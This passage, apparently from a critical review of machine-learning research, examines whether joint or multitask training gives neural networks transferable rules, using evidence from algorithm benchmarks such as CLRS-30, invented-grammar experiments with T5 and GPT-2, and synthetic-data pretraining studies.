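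In Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion weights, joint training raised the average score over the eight tasks from 41.8 to 53.2 per cent. About half of that increase came from one task, counting the pictures in a diagram, where the score rose from 10.4 to 57.1. The version with 7 billion weights had much higher single-task scores, which again left less room for improvement. Its average rose only from 66.1 to 67.0.

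Joint training lowered accuracy on the simplest task, counting the entities in the diagram, from 51.0 to 42.8 per cent in the smaller version and from 77.1 to 64.9 in the larger. With 800 test questions, the second drop is more than five standard errors. Zhang and colleagues think that this basic skill gains nothing from training on harder tasks, but that would explain an unchanged score better than a 12-point fall. Joint training doesn't always hurt counting, since it raised accuracy from 57.1 to 97.5 per cent in LLaVA-NEXT, a different model with 34 billion weights.

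The joint models in this study also trained on 51,200 examples, while each single-task model trained on 6,400, and both kinds made three passes through their data. All eight tasks use the same style of diagram, so the joint models got eight times as much practice at reading it. A single-task model trained on 51,200 examples of its own task would show how much of the gain comes from the variety of tasks and how much from the extra practice.

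## One network for thirty textbook algorithms

Textbook algorithms are easier to compare than the picture-puzzle datasets, because every step is written out and a researcher can count the steps that two algorithms share. One network learned thirty of these algorithms together in 2022, and by November 2026 a newer one scored about as well on all thirty as thirty networks trained separately. These results are strong evidence that a single set of weights can hold many algorithms. They are much weaker evidence of transfer, because joint training has improved scores little on average, and most of the large gains on particular algorithms could be explained by something other than a shared rule.

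### The benchmark and the shared processor

The thirty algorithms make up CLRS-30, a benchmark based on the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and named after the initials of the book's authors. The tasks include sorting a list, finding shortest routes on a map and locating a word in a text. Networks train on problems with at most 16 items and are tested on problems with 64 (20 and 80 for the two string-matching tasks). A correct sorting procedure works on lists of any length, so a network that has only learned what small problems look like should do worse on the larger ones. The score is roughly the share of the answer's parts that the network gets right. For sorting, this is the share of numbers in the list whose predecessor in sorted order the network identifies correctly.

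Each problem is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a route-finding task the nodes are places and the edges are roads, while in a sorting task each number is a node. The training data also contain hints, which record the algorithm's state after every step. The network learns to predict each hint from the one before until it reaches the answer. In the test it works only from its own predicted hints, so an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

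Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, used a design called encode-process-decode, which repeats three operations at every step:

1. An encoder turns the problem and the current hints into vectors of 128 numbers, one for each node, one for each edge and one for the graph as a whole.
2. A processor carries out one step of computation on these vectors.
3. A decoder turns the result into the next hints or, at the end, the answer.

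Every algorithm has its own encoder and decoder, which are mostly single layers, and all thirty use the same processor. Caruana's networks shared a hidden layer in much the same way. In its basic form, the processor computes

m_i = max over j of f(z_i, z_j, e_ij, g)

h_i = r(z_i, m_i)

z_i combines node i's encoded input with its state from the previous step, e_ij is the vector for the edge between nodes i and j, and g is the vector for the whole graph. The small networks f and r hold the shared weights. Each node receives a message from every node, keeps the largest value in each position, and computes its new state h_i from the result. The maximum can be taken over any number of messages, so a network trained on 16 nodes can also run on 64.

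### Gains and losses in the 2022 network

Ibarz and colleagues first trained specialist networks, each on a single algorithm. Their best design, Triplet-GMPNN, raised the average test score over the benchmark's eight algorithm families from 50.84 to 74.14 per cent. Its average over the thirty algorithms, which gives more weight to the larger families, was 75.98 per cent.

Part of the improvement came from letting the processor update edges as well as nodes. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, for example, finds the shortest route between every pair of nodes by repeating the rule

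d(i, j) = min over k of [d(i, k) + d(k, j)]

where d(i, j) is the length of the best known route from i to j. Each update involves three nodes, so the processor computes a small vector for every triple and then takes the maximum over k.

They then trained one processor on all thirty algorithms, taking a batch of 32 problems from each in turn for 10,000 rounds. This joint network matched the specialists on average, though the result depended on how they trained it. They had given the specialists a gate that lets a node keep its old state, because many algorithms change only a few nodes at a time. The gate raised the specialists' average significantly but made the joint network worse, so they left it out of the joint network.

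Another change, chunking, split each run of an algorithm into segments of 16 steps. Ibarz and colleagues introduced it to save memory and were surprised to find that it made the joint network much better on average, though it did worse on one algorithm, Bellman-Ford. With chunking, the error on the final answer counts only in segments that contain the end of a run, which shifts the balance between hints and answers for algorithms with long runs. A gain on one of those algorithms might therefore come from the new balance rather than from the other 29 tasks. Comparing the joint network with specialists trained with chunking would show which.

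The joint network was trained on as many problems of each kind as the corresponding specialist, but its processor received 300,000 weight updates, compared with 10,000 for each specialist's. Some specialists may still have been improving when their training ended.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, give scores for 15 of the algorithms. They picked algorithms that gained from joint training or, in their judgement, lost only slightly, so the list may leave out some larger losses. These are ten of them:

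| Algorithm | Specialist | Joint, all thirty | Gain | Trained with one partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt (string matching) | 19.5 | 51.6 | +32.1 | 65.7 |
| Heapsort | 31.0 | 55.6 | +24.6 | 46.6 |
| Quicksort | 64.6 | 75.1 | +10.5 | 88.4 |
| Insertion sort | 78.1 | 87.0 | +8.9 | 95.8 |
| Strongly connected components | 43.4 | 48.5 | +5.1 | 73.4 |
| Prim | 86.4 | 86.3 | −0.1 | 92.6 |
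| Dijkstra | 96.1 | 94.3 | −1.8 | 97.4 |
| Binary search | 77.6 | 69.3 | −8.3 | 79.2 |
| Bubble sort | 67.7 | 52.9 | −14.7 | 70.3 |
| Jarvis' march (outline of a set of points) | 91.0 | 74.5 | −16.5 | 94.4 |

Of the 15 algorithms, 6 gained and 9 lost. Algorithms with weak specialists gained the most, as in the picture puzzles. But bubble sort lost almost 15 points, even though the other three sorting algorithms, which produce the same kind of answer, all gained. The scores also vary a lot between runs. For example, the joint network's heapsort score has a standard deviation of 16 points.

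The last column comes from an attempt to find which tasks help which others. Li, Peng and colleagues built a network that can consult stored training examples from all thirty tasks while solving a problem. For each task, they recorded which other task's examples received the most weight, then trained the two as a pair. Paired training beat the specialist on all 15 algorithms, though by only 0.03 points on one, and beat joint training on 14.

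Most of the partners came from a different family of algorithms. Knuth-Morris-Pratt was paired with quicksort, for example, and strongly connected components with task scheduling. Li, Peng and colleagues suggest that a task from the same family adds little information beyond the target's own data. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that almost any partner would have helped. They did not train the tasks with randomly chosen partners, so the experiment doesn't show that the chosen partner's content mattered.

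### Transfer between algorithms with the same control flow

If networks reuse rules at all, they should do so between algorithms that differ in a single line. Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues (2021), in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, tested several such cases. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from a starting node, and Prim's finds the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes. Both give each node a number called a key, take the node u with the smallest key out of a queue, update the keys of its neighbours v, and repeat until the queue is empty. They differ only in the value they offer each neighbour, where w(u, v) is the weight of the edge:

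| Algorithm | Value offered to neighbour v |
|---|---|
| Prim | w(u, v) |
| Dijkstra | key(u) + w(u, v) |
| Widest path | the smaller of key(u) and w(u, v) |
| Most reliable path | key(u) × w(u, v) |

For the last two, a larger key is better, so the comparisons are reversed.

The network learned one algorithm with its intermediate steps and a related one from only inputs and final answers. It trained on 20-node graphs and was tested on graphs with up to 100 nodes. Xhonneux and colleagues tried three standard forms of transfer: freezing the trained processor and training only a new encoder and decoder, letting the processor's weights keep changing, and adding the outputs of a frozen processor and a new trainable one. They compared these with joint training, in which the network trained on both algorithms together but received intermediate steps for only one. The table gives the percentage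 of nodes with the wrong predecessor on 100-node graphs. The network learned Dijkstra using Prim as the related algorithm, and most reliable path using widest path.

| Training | Dijkstra | Most reliable path |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone, without steps | 38.8 | 76.0 |
| Frozen processor | 89.5 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuned processor | 96.2 | 77.4 |
| Frozen and new processor together | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| Joint training | 28.2 | 26.7 |

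Ordinary transfer performed very poorly on Dijkstra and made little difference to most reliable path. Joint training cut the error on most reliable path by almost 50 percentage points. When the network trained on the steps of most reliable path itself, its error was 17.1 per cent, so joint training achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement that training on those steps gave.

The gain on Dijkstra is less certain. A simpler version of the network had an error rate of 19.4 per cent when it trained on Dijkstra alone and 30.3 per cent with joint training. Results varied so much across types of graph that neither the gain nor this increase in errors means much. For algorithms that update all the nodes at once, such as Bellman-Ford, joint training helped the simpler network but not the more flexible one. Xhonneux and colleagues think that a graph network already works in this parallel way, so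 it has less to learn from another algorithm.

The frozen processor's failure is fairly strong evidence that it had not learned a reusable rule. Each algorithm had its own encoder so that the processor would hold only what the algorithms share, a loop that takes out the best node and updates its neighbours. If the processor had learned that loop in a general form, Dijkstra would have needed only a new encoder that adds key(u) to the weight. Another explanation, also given in the paper, is that the processor may have contained the loop but needed inputs in a form that the new encoder did not learn to produce.

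Xhonneux and colleagues hypothesize that good weights for one algorithm are not close to good weights for a similar one. Joint training avoids this problem because it searches from the start for a single set of weights that works for both. On this account, the related algorithm guides the search towards weights that also work on larger graphs, but the network doesn't first learn a procedure and then apply it elsewhere.

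### Counting the steps that two algorithms share

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, measured how much algorithms have in common by comparing their hints. Their example is a five-node graph with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–5 and 4–5. Each search starts at node 1. A node is labelled with its own number until the search reaches it, and then with the number of the node from which it was reached.

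Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of a node before it goes further out. Depth-first search moves on from each new node straight away and turns back only when it gets stuck. Bellman-Ford finds the cheapest routes, and the edge weights in the example make it fill in the same labels as breadth-first search. The labels of nodes 1 to 5 after each step are:

| Step | Breadth-first search | Bellman-Ford | Depth-first search |
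|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 1 | 1 1 3 4 5 | 1 1 3 4 5 | 1 1 3 4 5 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 4 5 | 1 1 1 4 5 | 1 1 3 2 5 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 2 5 | 1 1 1 2 5 | 1 1 3 2 4 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 2 2 | 1 1 1 2 2 | 1 1 5 2 4 |

Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford agree at every step here because breadth-first search is equivalent to Bellman-Ford on a graph whose edges all have the same weight. On other graphs, a route with more edges sometimes has a lower total weight, and the two algorithms then differ. Across all the training graphs, they share 75 per cent of their labels, and depth-first search shares about 30 per cent with each of them.

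Such percentages depend on how you count matches. In the example, depth-first search matches breadth-first search in only one complete step out of four, but in 14 of the 20 individual labels. Many of these label matches are uninformative, because node 1 keeps its label throughout and node 2 keeps the same one from the first step on. The numbers are useful for ranking pairs of algorithms, but I wouldn't read the 30 per cent as an absolute measure of shared reasoning.

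### From affinity scores to a tree of tasks

Shared labels don't guarantee that two tasks help each other in training, so Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated that separately. The affinity score of task j for task i is

T(i, j) = average of L_i(S) over the random groups S that contain both i and j

where L_i(S) is the network's error on validation problems of task i after training on the tasks in S. A low value means that i does well in j's company. In an invented example, suppose that breadth-first search has errors of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 in the three groups that include Bellman-Ford, and 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 in the three that include depth-first search. The averages are 0.12 and 0.25, so Bellman-Ford is the better partner.

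The study used 12 graph algorithms and 200 random groups of three, which means that a given pair occurs together in about nine groups. Training 200 networks would be expensive, so Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one network on all the tasks and estimated the rest. Close to its trained weights W₀, a network's output is nearly linear in the weights:

output(W) ≈ output(W₀) + gradient · (W − W₀)

With this approximation, finding the weights for each group becomes a small regression that takes seconds. For graph neural networks, the approximation's error was under 1 per cent when the weights changed by up to 10 per cent.

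The scores then determine which tasks share which layers. All the tasks share the first layer. An algorithm sorts them into clusters of tasks that do well together, and each cluster gets its own copy of the next layer. The procedure repeats inside each cluster with the earlier layers fixed. The result is a tree in which similar tasks share more layers than dissimilar ones.

The tree for the 12 algorithms groups breadth-first search with Bellman-Ford, Prim with Dijkstra, and five tasks related to depth-first search with each other. The method uses only errors, not direct comparisons of the hints, so the grouping is good evidence that common steps affect which tasks train well together. Swapping tasks between branches, such as Kruskal's algorithm (another way to find the connecting edges with the lowest total weight) and breadth-first search, lowered the score by more than 2 points.

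The paper's headline gain of 3.7 points is relative to one network that shares everything. The comparison with separate networks looks quite different:

| Base network | One network per task | One shared network | Branching network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 86.0 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Message-passing network | 75.2 | 71.6 | 74.6 |

With the Edge Transformer, a design that keeps a state for every pair of nodes, branching scored 1.3 points above the single-task baseline. With the simpler message-passing network, it scored 0.6 points below. Most of the 3.7-point gain therefore came from undoing the negative transfer caused by complete sharing. That gain may be slightly smaller than reported, because the shared Edge Transformer's 12 individual scores average 84.8 per cent, not 83.6. Branching needed 49 gigabytes of memory, compared with 126 for the separate networks.

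The effect on individual algorithms again varied widely around the average. Compared with separate networks, branching with the Edge Transformer raised Floyd-Warshall from 61.5 to 82.8 per cent and Dijkstra from 91.9 to 98.7. Depth-first search fell from 65.6 to 42.6, below the 51.4 it scored in the network that shared everything, even though branching grouped it with its closest relatives.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many training graphs a network needs to bring its error on Dijkstra and Prim below 1 per cent. Training on both together increased the number. This seems to conflict with Xhonneux and colleagues' finding that related algorithms help each other, but the target algorithm in their experiments came without intermediate steps, so a related algorithm with steps supplied something the training data lacked. When both algorithms come with their own steps, each has less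 to add to the other, and they still compete for the same weights.

### One block for all thirty in 2026

Scores on CLRS-30 have risen greatly since 2022. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained networks on final answers alone, without hints, and reached 97.04 per cent with a separate block of layers for each task. A single block of the same size, trained on all thirty tasks, reached 97.20 per cent, averaged over three random seeds. This shared block has about 147,000 weights, plus small input and output layers for each task.

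The block keeps a vector for every pair of items. To update the pair (a, b), it tests the links from a to k and from k to b for each possible intermediate item k, much as Floyd-Warshall does. Half of its channels count the items that pass both tests and output only comparisons between the counts. The others keep the strength of the best item. The same block runs repeatedly, usually eight times, and the output layers then produce the answer.

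The 0.16-point advantage comes from a comparison that isn't like for like. An earlier shared block averaged 96.87 per cent, slightly below the separate blocks, and Mohsenvand then made two changes to it:

| | Separate blocks | Shared block before the changes | Shared block after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scheduling | 89.00 | 91.85 | 99.07 |
| Depth-first search | 72.97 | 73.03 | 79.62 |
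| Average of all thirty | 97.04 | 96.87 | 97.20 |

In task scheduling, each job has a deadline and the algorithm chooses the order of the jobs. The final shared block received the deadlines divided by the number of jobs, which puts them on the same scale as the positions in the schedule. The separate blocks received them undivided. Sharing alone can account for at most the increase from 89.00 to 91.85, and the other 7 points came from rescaling the deadlines.

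For depth-first search, the shared block ran for as many loops as the graph has nodes, 64 in the test, while the separate blocks ran for eight. Eight loops are very few for a 64-node graph, because depth-first search has to visit nodes one after another. Mohsenvand also ran blocks of the same design, apparently the separately trained ones, for 64 loops. Their three seeds scored 96.63, 76.03 and 87.60 per cent, an average of 86.8, which is about 7 points above the shared block. Using this figure would raise the separate blocks' overall average to about 97.5 per cent.

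These two tasks gained 16.7 points in total, which adds 0.56 to an average over thirty. The average rose by only 0.16, so the other 28 tasks must have lost about 0.4 points on average. With every task at eight loops, the final shared block averaged 96.92 per cent, which still includes the gain from the new deadline units.

The shared and separate blocks also differ in how much training they get, and no design can fully remove this difference. Each separate block trained for 80,000 steps on batches of 32 problems. A shared block trained on as many problems of every kind gets thirty times as many weight updates, while one given the same number of updates trains on a thirtieth as many problems of each kind. Reporting both versions would show how much the choice matters.

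Sharing appears to have lowered scores by a few tenths of a point while saving 29 blocks. This is a good result for anyone who wants one compact model, but the transfer gain is approximately zero. Separate blocks already averaged 97 per cent, so most tasks had very little room for improvement.

### Common steps and general rules

The evidence so far suggests that learning one algorithm helps a network learn another mainly when the two share steps. By the definitions used here that looks like task overlap, but the line between overlap and a general rule is blurred for algorithms. Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford, for example, share the intermediate step of updating a neighbour's key if the new route is shorter. That step also works for any nodes, weights and graph size, as a general rule should.

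Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford often produce identical labels, so a network could do well on both by memorising common label patterns without learning any general operation. Prim and Dijkstra can follow the same loop but produce different labels. For example, in a graph with edge weights of 2 for s–a, 3 for s–b and 2 for a–b, both algorithms start from s and visit a and then b. Prim connects b to a because that edge has weight 2, while the edge from s has weight 3. Dijkstra connects b to s because the direct route has length 3, while the route through a has length 4.

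A gain between Prim and Dijkstra is therefore better evidence for a shared operation than a gain between breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford. The results for Prim and Dijkstra are mixed. Dijkstra gained almost 7 points in the branching network, where it is next to Prim, and Prim's score stayed about the same. But the frozen processor trained on Prim was nearly useless for Dijkstra, and training on both algorithms increased the number of graphs needed.

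High benchmark scores don't show whether a network has learned the general operation either. In the official Bellman-Ford test, the correct routes are only 4 to 7 edges long. Mohsenvand tested a shared block, trained on 11 of the hardest tasks, on much deeper graphs. Its Bellman-Ford score fell to 77.3 per cent on graphs with 256 nodes and to 50.9 per cent on chain-shaped graphs with 64 nodes, the size used in the official test.

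Mohsenvand also ran an even more direct test, which changes the numbers in a problem without changing the right answer, for example by shifting the length of every route between the same two nodes by the same amount. A network that follows the rule exactly should give the same answers. Blocks of the design that produced the 97 per cent averages changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers on Bellman-Ford, or 31 per cent. They have not learned the textbook rule, though what they have learned works very well on graphs like those in the benchmark.

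A different version, which receives numbers only through comparisons and carries no continuous values between loops, changed none of its answers in over 5 million trials. It also solved depth-first search perfectly on graphs with up to 128 nodes. It achieved these results through its architecture and by training on one task at a time. On this benchmark, network design has done far more than joint training to produce behaviour that looks like a general rule.

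None of these studies included a contrast task, though one is easy to construct for algorithms. A researcher could alter Prim to take a random node from the queue instead of the one with the smallest key, while keeping the graphs, label format and number of steps the same. If training on the altered version improved performance on Dijkstra as much as training on the real one, the gain would not come from the rule for choosing the next node.

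## A controlled test with invented grammars

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, included a contrast task, which the studies of picture puzzles and algorithms lacked. They trained two language models to translate sentences made of odd words, then tested how well the models translated ordinary English words under the same grammar. Training on the odd words raised accuracy by 53 points in one model and 40 in the other, while the contrast task barely raised it. This is much better evidence of a reusable rule than the gains on puzzles or algorithms. But models that started from random weights gained only about two points, so the effect seems to depend heavily on what the two models had already learned from English text.

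### Three tasks and three training arms

An and colleagues define abstraction by transfer. On their definition, a model has learned an abstract concept from one task if the concept helps it learn another task that has the same underlying rules but none of the same surface details. They use three tasks: a source task A, a target task B with A's grammar, and a contrast task C with A's words but a different grammar. These give three ways to train a model:

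- ⇑B, the control: train on B only.
- A ⇒ B, the main experiment: train on A, then on B.
- C ⇒ B, the contrast: train on C, then on B.

The test is always on B, and Δ(A ⇒ B) is the transfer gain of A ⇒ B over the single-task baseline, ⇑B. If the model learned the grammar from A, Δ(A ⇒ B) should be large and Δ(C ⇒ B) should be much smaller or close to zero.

Each task consists of translating English-like sentences into a notation with brackets. In A and B, the verb comes first and the people or things involved follow in brackets. Here is a short example of each task, with the sentences for A and C cut down to their first two clauses:

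| Task | Sentence | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Soke incurve huave the soon upon | INCURVE (SOKE) LG UPON (SOON) |
| B | Emma liked that a girl saw | LIKE (EMMA) CCOMP SEE (GIRL) |
| C | Soke incurve huave the soon upon | (SOON) UPON LG (SOKE) INCURVE |

The words in A come from an English word list, but their English meanings are irrelevant. "Soke" and "soon" act as nouns, "incurve" and "upon" as verbs, and "huave" as the word "that". A and B share no content words, but both use "the", "a", the full stop and the brackets. C has the same input grammar as A but reverses the word order of the translation.

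B comes from COGS, a benchmark whose training sentences are deliberately simpler than its test sentences. The training sentences contain at most two levels of embedded clauses, and phrases such as "beside a bed" describe only the object of a sentence. Half of the test has up to 12 levels of embedding. One of the shorter examples is "Emma admired that Daniel liked that James meant that a lion froze". The other half attaches phrases to the subject, as in "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". The average test sentence has 34 words, compared with 9.5 in B's training set.

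Task A does contain long chains of clauses and subjects with phrases attached. A model that connects A's grammar with B's can therefore apply what it learned from A to the test, while a model trained only on B has to extrapolate.

### The results

The two models were T5-Base, from Google, and GPT-2 Medium, from OpenAI. Both are small by current standards, with about 220 and 345 million weights. An and colleagues trained them on 34,175 sentences from A or C and on 24,155 from B. They repeated this with three sets of odd words and two random seeds each, and averaged the six results. A translation counted as correct only if every word and bracket was right. These are the test scores in per cent:

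| Model and test | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, average | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| T5, embedded clauses | 23.1 | 88.2 | 15.4 |
| T5, phrases on the subject | 14.3 | 55.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-2, average | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-2, embedded clauses | 1.9 | 48.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, phrases on the subject | 14.1 | 47.6 | 13.6 |

T5's score on embedded clauses after training on A ranged from 72.8 to 96.9 per cent across runs. Even the lowest score was more than three times the control score, a gain too large for chance to explain.

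### Why the contrast arm matters

Compared with the control, a model trained on A has had up to 100,000 more weight updates, practice writing the bracket notation, and exposure to much longer sentences. Any of these might help on B without the model learning a grammar. The model trained on C had the same number of updates and practised with the same words, brackets and sentence lengths, but it did no better than the control, so none of these differences can explain the gain by itself.

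To translate a sentence from C, the model has to work out which noun goes with which verb in a long chain of clauses, just as in A. If this skill were enough to improve performance on B, C should have helped as well. The model seems to have needed to learn the whole mapping from a pattern in the sentence to a pattern in the translation.

The design has two weaknesses. First, training on C might hurt performance on B, because a model that has learned to write everything backwards has to unlearn the habit. This could hide a general benefit from the extra training, and T5 did end up 2.7 points below the control after training on C. Second, reversing the translation changes the answer format as well as the grammar, so a shared format could account for some of the gain from A.

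Some evidence on both points comes from versions of A that An and colleagues altered only partly. They changed the grammar of either the sentences or the translations, then tested T5 on embedded clauses, where it scored 23.1 in the control and 88.2 with the unaltered A.

| Change to task A | Changed in the sentences | Changed in the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant words added / nouns left out | 86.0 | 41.6 |
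| Word order reversed within each clause | 76.2 | 33.5 |
| Clauses nested in a new way | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| Word order reversed throughout | 15.0 | 15.4 |

All the altered versions except full reversal still helped, so the benefit doesn't require an exact match. But changing the translations reduced the gain far more than changing the sentences did. Reversing the words within each clause of the translations, while keeping the clauses in order, cut the gain from 65 points to about 10. What the models learned from A therefore applied to new words, which is part of what a general rule should do, but it was closely tied to the form of the output.

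Training on several altered grammars together worked better than training on one. The best single altered translation grammar scored 41.6 per cent, while a mixture of all four, with a label on each sentence showing which grammar to use, scored 55.3. A mixture that included the correct grammar scored 74.0, which was 14 points lower than training on the correct grammar alone.

### When the transfer appeared, and where in the network

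An and colleagues saved a copy of T5 after every 1,000 steps of training on A, trained each copy on B, and tested it. Accuracy on A reached 90 per cent of its peak about 48,000 steps before accuracy on B did. They interpret this as the model memorising first and abstracting later. Early on, the model presumably relied on patterns tied to A's particular words, which are useless for B. Good performance on the source task therefore doesn't mean that training has gone on long enough. If they had stopped when T5 seemed to have mastered A, they would have measured much less transfer.

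They also looked for the part of the network that holds the grammar. T5-Base has 432 attention heads, components that pick out relevant words elsewhere in the text and pass on information from them. The researchers removed one head at a time and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model gives the correct words a lower probability. For each head h they calculated

score(h) = rise in perplexity on B's test sentences − rise in perplexity on B's training sentences

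The subtraction is meant to discount heads that only store B's vocabulary. About a dozen heads had high scores, most of them in the middle of the network.

Next, they froze the 36 highest-scoring heads so that training on B couldn't change them. Accuracy rose from 92.8 to 96.6 per cent, removing about half of the errors. Freezing 36 random heads gave 92.9 per cent. This suggests that the chosen heads held something the model could use on B unchanged, and that further training partly overwrote it. In the algorithm experiments, by contrast, a frozen processor trained on Prim's algorithm was nearly useless for Dijkstra's. The 3.8-point improvement is probably a little inflated, because the researchers chose the heads using the same test sentences on which they measured accuracy.

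Larger models also seem to have heads of this kind. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, two examples of a pattern such as ABA or ABB made of random words. The model completed a third example correctly 95 per cent of the time. To find the heads responsible, the researchers copied internal signals from one prompt into another in which the same word played the other role. They identified three groups: heads in early layers that convert words into roles such as "A", heads that predict which role comes next, and heads that find the word that fills that role. This is good evidence that a pretrained model can represent a rule separately from the words. It doesn't show which training produced the ability, because the researchers studied a model that was already trained.

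*Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (2024) reports a less favourable result with letter sequences. The predictions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 were no different when earlier sequences shared variables with the test than when they did not.

A head can matter for a task without containing the task's rule. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found heads whose removal damaged one kind of calculation and whose signals revealed which calculation the prompt asked for. But in the cases tested, moving those signals to another prompt didn't move the calculation. In one model, a signal from a prompt about adding times raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 in a prompt about subtracting them. A control signal, from a prompt that also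 asked for subtraction, raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something about the context rather than an instruction to add. Quirke tested only some heads and some ways of moving signals, so there may be a portable signal elsewhere. Still, it is safer to say that the heads in the T5 result help the model reuse the grammar than that they contain it.

### How much came from pretraining

An and colleagues repeated the main experiment with networks of the same design that started from random weights. These networks scored above 98 per cent on new sentences from task A. On B, they scored as follows:

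| Model with random starting weights | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The gains were 2.0 and 1.7 points, compared with 53 and 40 for the pretrained models. For T5, more than half of the small gain also appeared after training on C. So a high score on unseen sentences didn't mean that the network had learned a rule it could apply to new words. It may have learned how each of A's words behaves without learning that they belong to classes, such as "verb", that could also include B's words.

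None of the four explanations of a transfer gain fits this result neatly on its own. A general rule should help without pretraining, and earlier knowledge should still help after a contrast task, but the gain disappeared in both cases. The most plausible explanation is a combination in which the models used categories from pretraining to learn a new rule quickly.

English grammar probably explains much of the gain. The sentences in A use English word order, so a pretrained model can probably recognise "soke incurve" as a subject and a verb, even though the words make no sense. T5 also needed surprisingly little data, scoring 75.1 per cent on embedded clauses after training on only about 1,700 sentences from A. Multiplying the data by 400 raised the score to just 89.2. Larger models, which generally know more about language, gained more. T5-Large rose from 19.5 to 94.0 per cent, while T5-Small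 rose from 9.0 to 34.4 and the smallest GPT-2 from 0.0 to 3.5.

But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the control and contrast models had it too. The bracket notation isn't English, and only the models trained on A learned to map long sentences to it, so they must have learned the mapping during the experiment. Pretraining probably gave them a way of describing sentences, in terms of subjects and verbs, that made the mapping easy to learn and independent of particular words.

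A second test used logic instead of sentences, but its result is inconclusive. Four made-up symbols stood for logical operations, such as "a1" for AND and "c3" for OR. The operations formed a chain in task A's expressions and a tree in task B's. B's training set almost completely left out the operation on which the model was tested. T5 scored 70.1 per cent after training on B only, 88.9 after also training on A, and 71.2 after also training on C, where the same symbols had other meanings. Unlike in the grammar test, A and B directly shared the meaning of "a1", so the model could gain by learning in A what "a1" does.

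A better test would start with a pretrained model and give both A and B a grammar unlike that of any natural language. If training on A still raised the score on B by tens of points, the model must have learned the grammar during the experiment. If the gain mostly disappeared, the original gain would have depended on the model's prior knowledge of English.

### Contrast tasks with newer models

The closest recent counterpart is *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, by Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026). They trained small language models on an abstract memory task before any ordinary text. The model sees a list of instructions to add an item to a stack or remove one, and has to give the final contents. Removal takes the most recent item. In the contrast task, the instructions are the same, but removal takes the oldest item, as in a queue. For example, after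 "add A, add B, remove, add C", a stack holds A and C, and a queue holds B and C.

Next, the models trained on 2.7 or 7.2 billion words and word pieces of web text, depending on their size, and then on questions that require several facts. The stack task made up about 1 per cent of the training data, but it raised the smaller model's F1 score on the MuSiQue question set by 3.9 points. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the correct ones. The models improved on questions where each step depends on the previous one, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts. Models that warmed up on the queue task did worse than models that skipped the warm-up.

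This again makes generic benefits of extra training an unlikely explanation. When Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the stack-trained weights within each layer's blocks, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared. It's still unclear what rule the stack shares with multi-step questions, or why the queue lacks it. Most of the gain remained on two of the three question sets when the stack's final contents were shuffled in the answers, which breaks part of the rule. Because the queue task did harm, the difference between the stack and the queue is larger than the stack's benefit.

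Pretraining played almost the opposite role in this study from the one it played for T5 and GPT-2. In one experiment, a small network with random initial weights trained on the stack task, then directly on following links between symbols, with newly initialised symbol representations. It learned the second task quickly and almost perfectly, so useful transfer doesn't always require pretraining on language. When the stack task came after language training, it gave no gain on the questions. One possible reason for the difference is that A and B had the same grammar, which the models could reuse immediately, whereas the stack task seems to influence how a network learns everything that follows.

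A gain from artificial data can also have little to do with the structure of that data. In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025), models trained first on an artificial language with "opening" and "closing" symbols did better on English than models trained first on artificial languages from earlier work. But they didn't sort English words into classes resembling "opening" and "closing". The paper suggests that the artificial language made the network's representation of words more flexible, which is closer to making optimisation easier than to learning a rule.

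Newer models with more pretraining need a different control, because extra training may just teach them how to present an answer. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles about fictional people and on made-up arithmetic problems, rewarding each right answer. Scores on real multi-step questions improved. As a control, they rewarded the models only for putting the answer between the right markers. On the HotpotQA questions, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 0.02 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Qwen3-0.6B's only from 0.36 to 0.38.

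For Qwen2.5, then, a large part of any gain could come from format alone. For Qwen3-0.6B, format explains very little, and training on the arithmetic problems raised its score to 0.48. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine facts. That may be right, but the control changed what earned a reward and left the logic of the problems the same. A control closer to task C would still reward right answers but break the links between the facts, so that combining them no longer helped.

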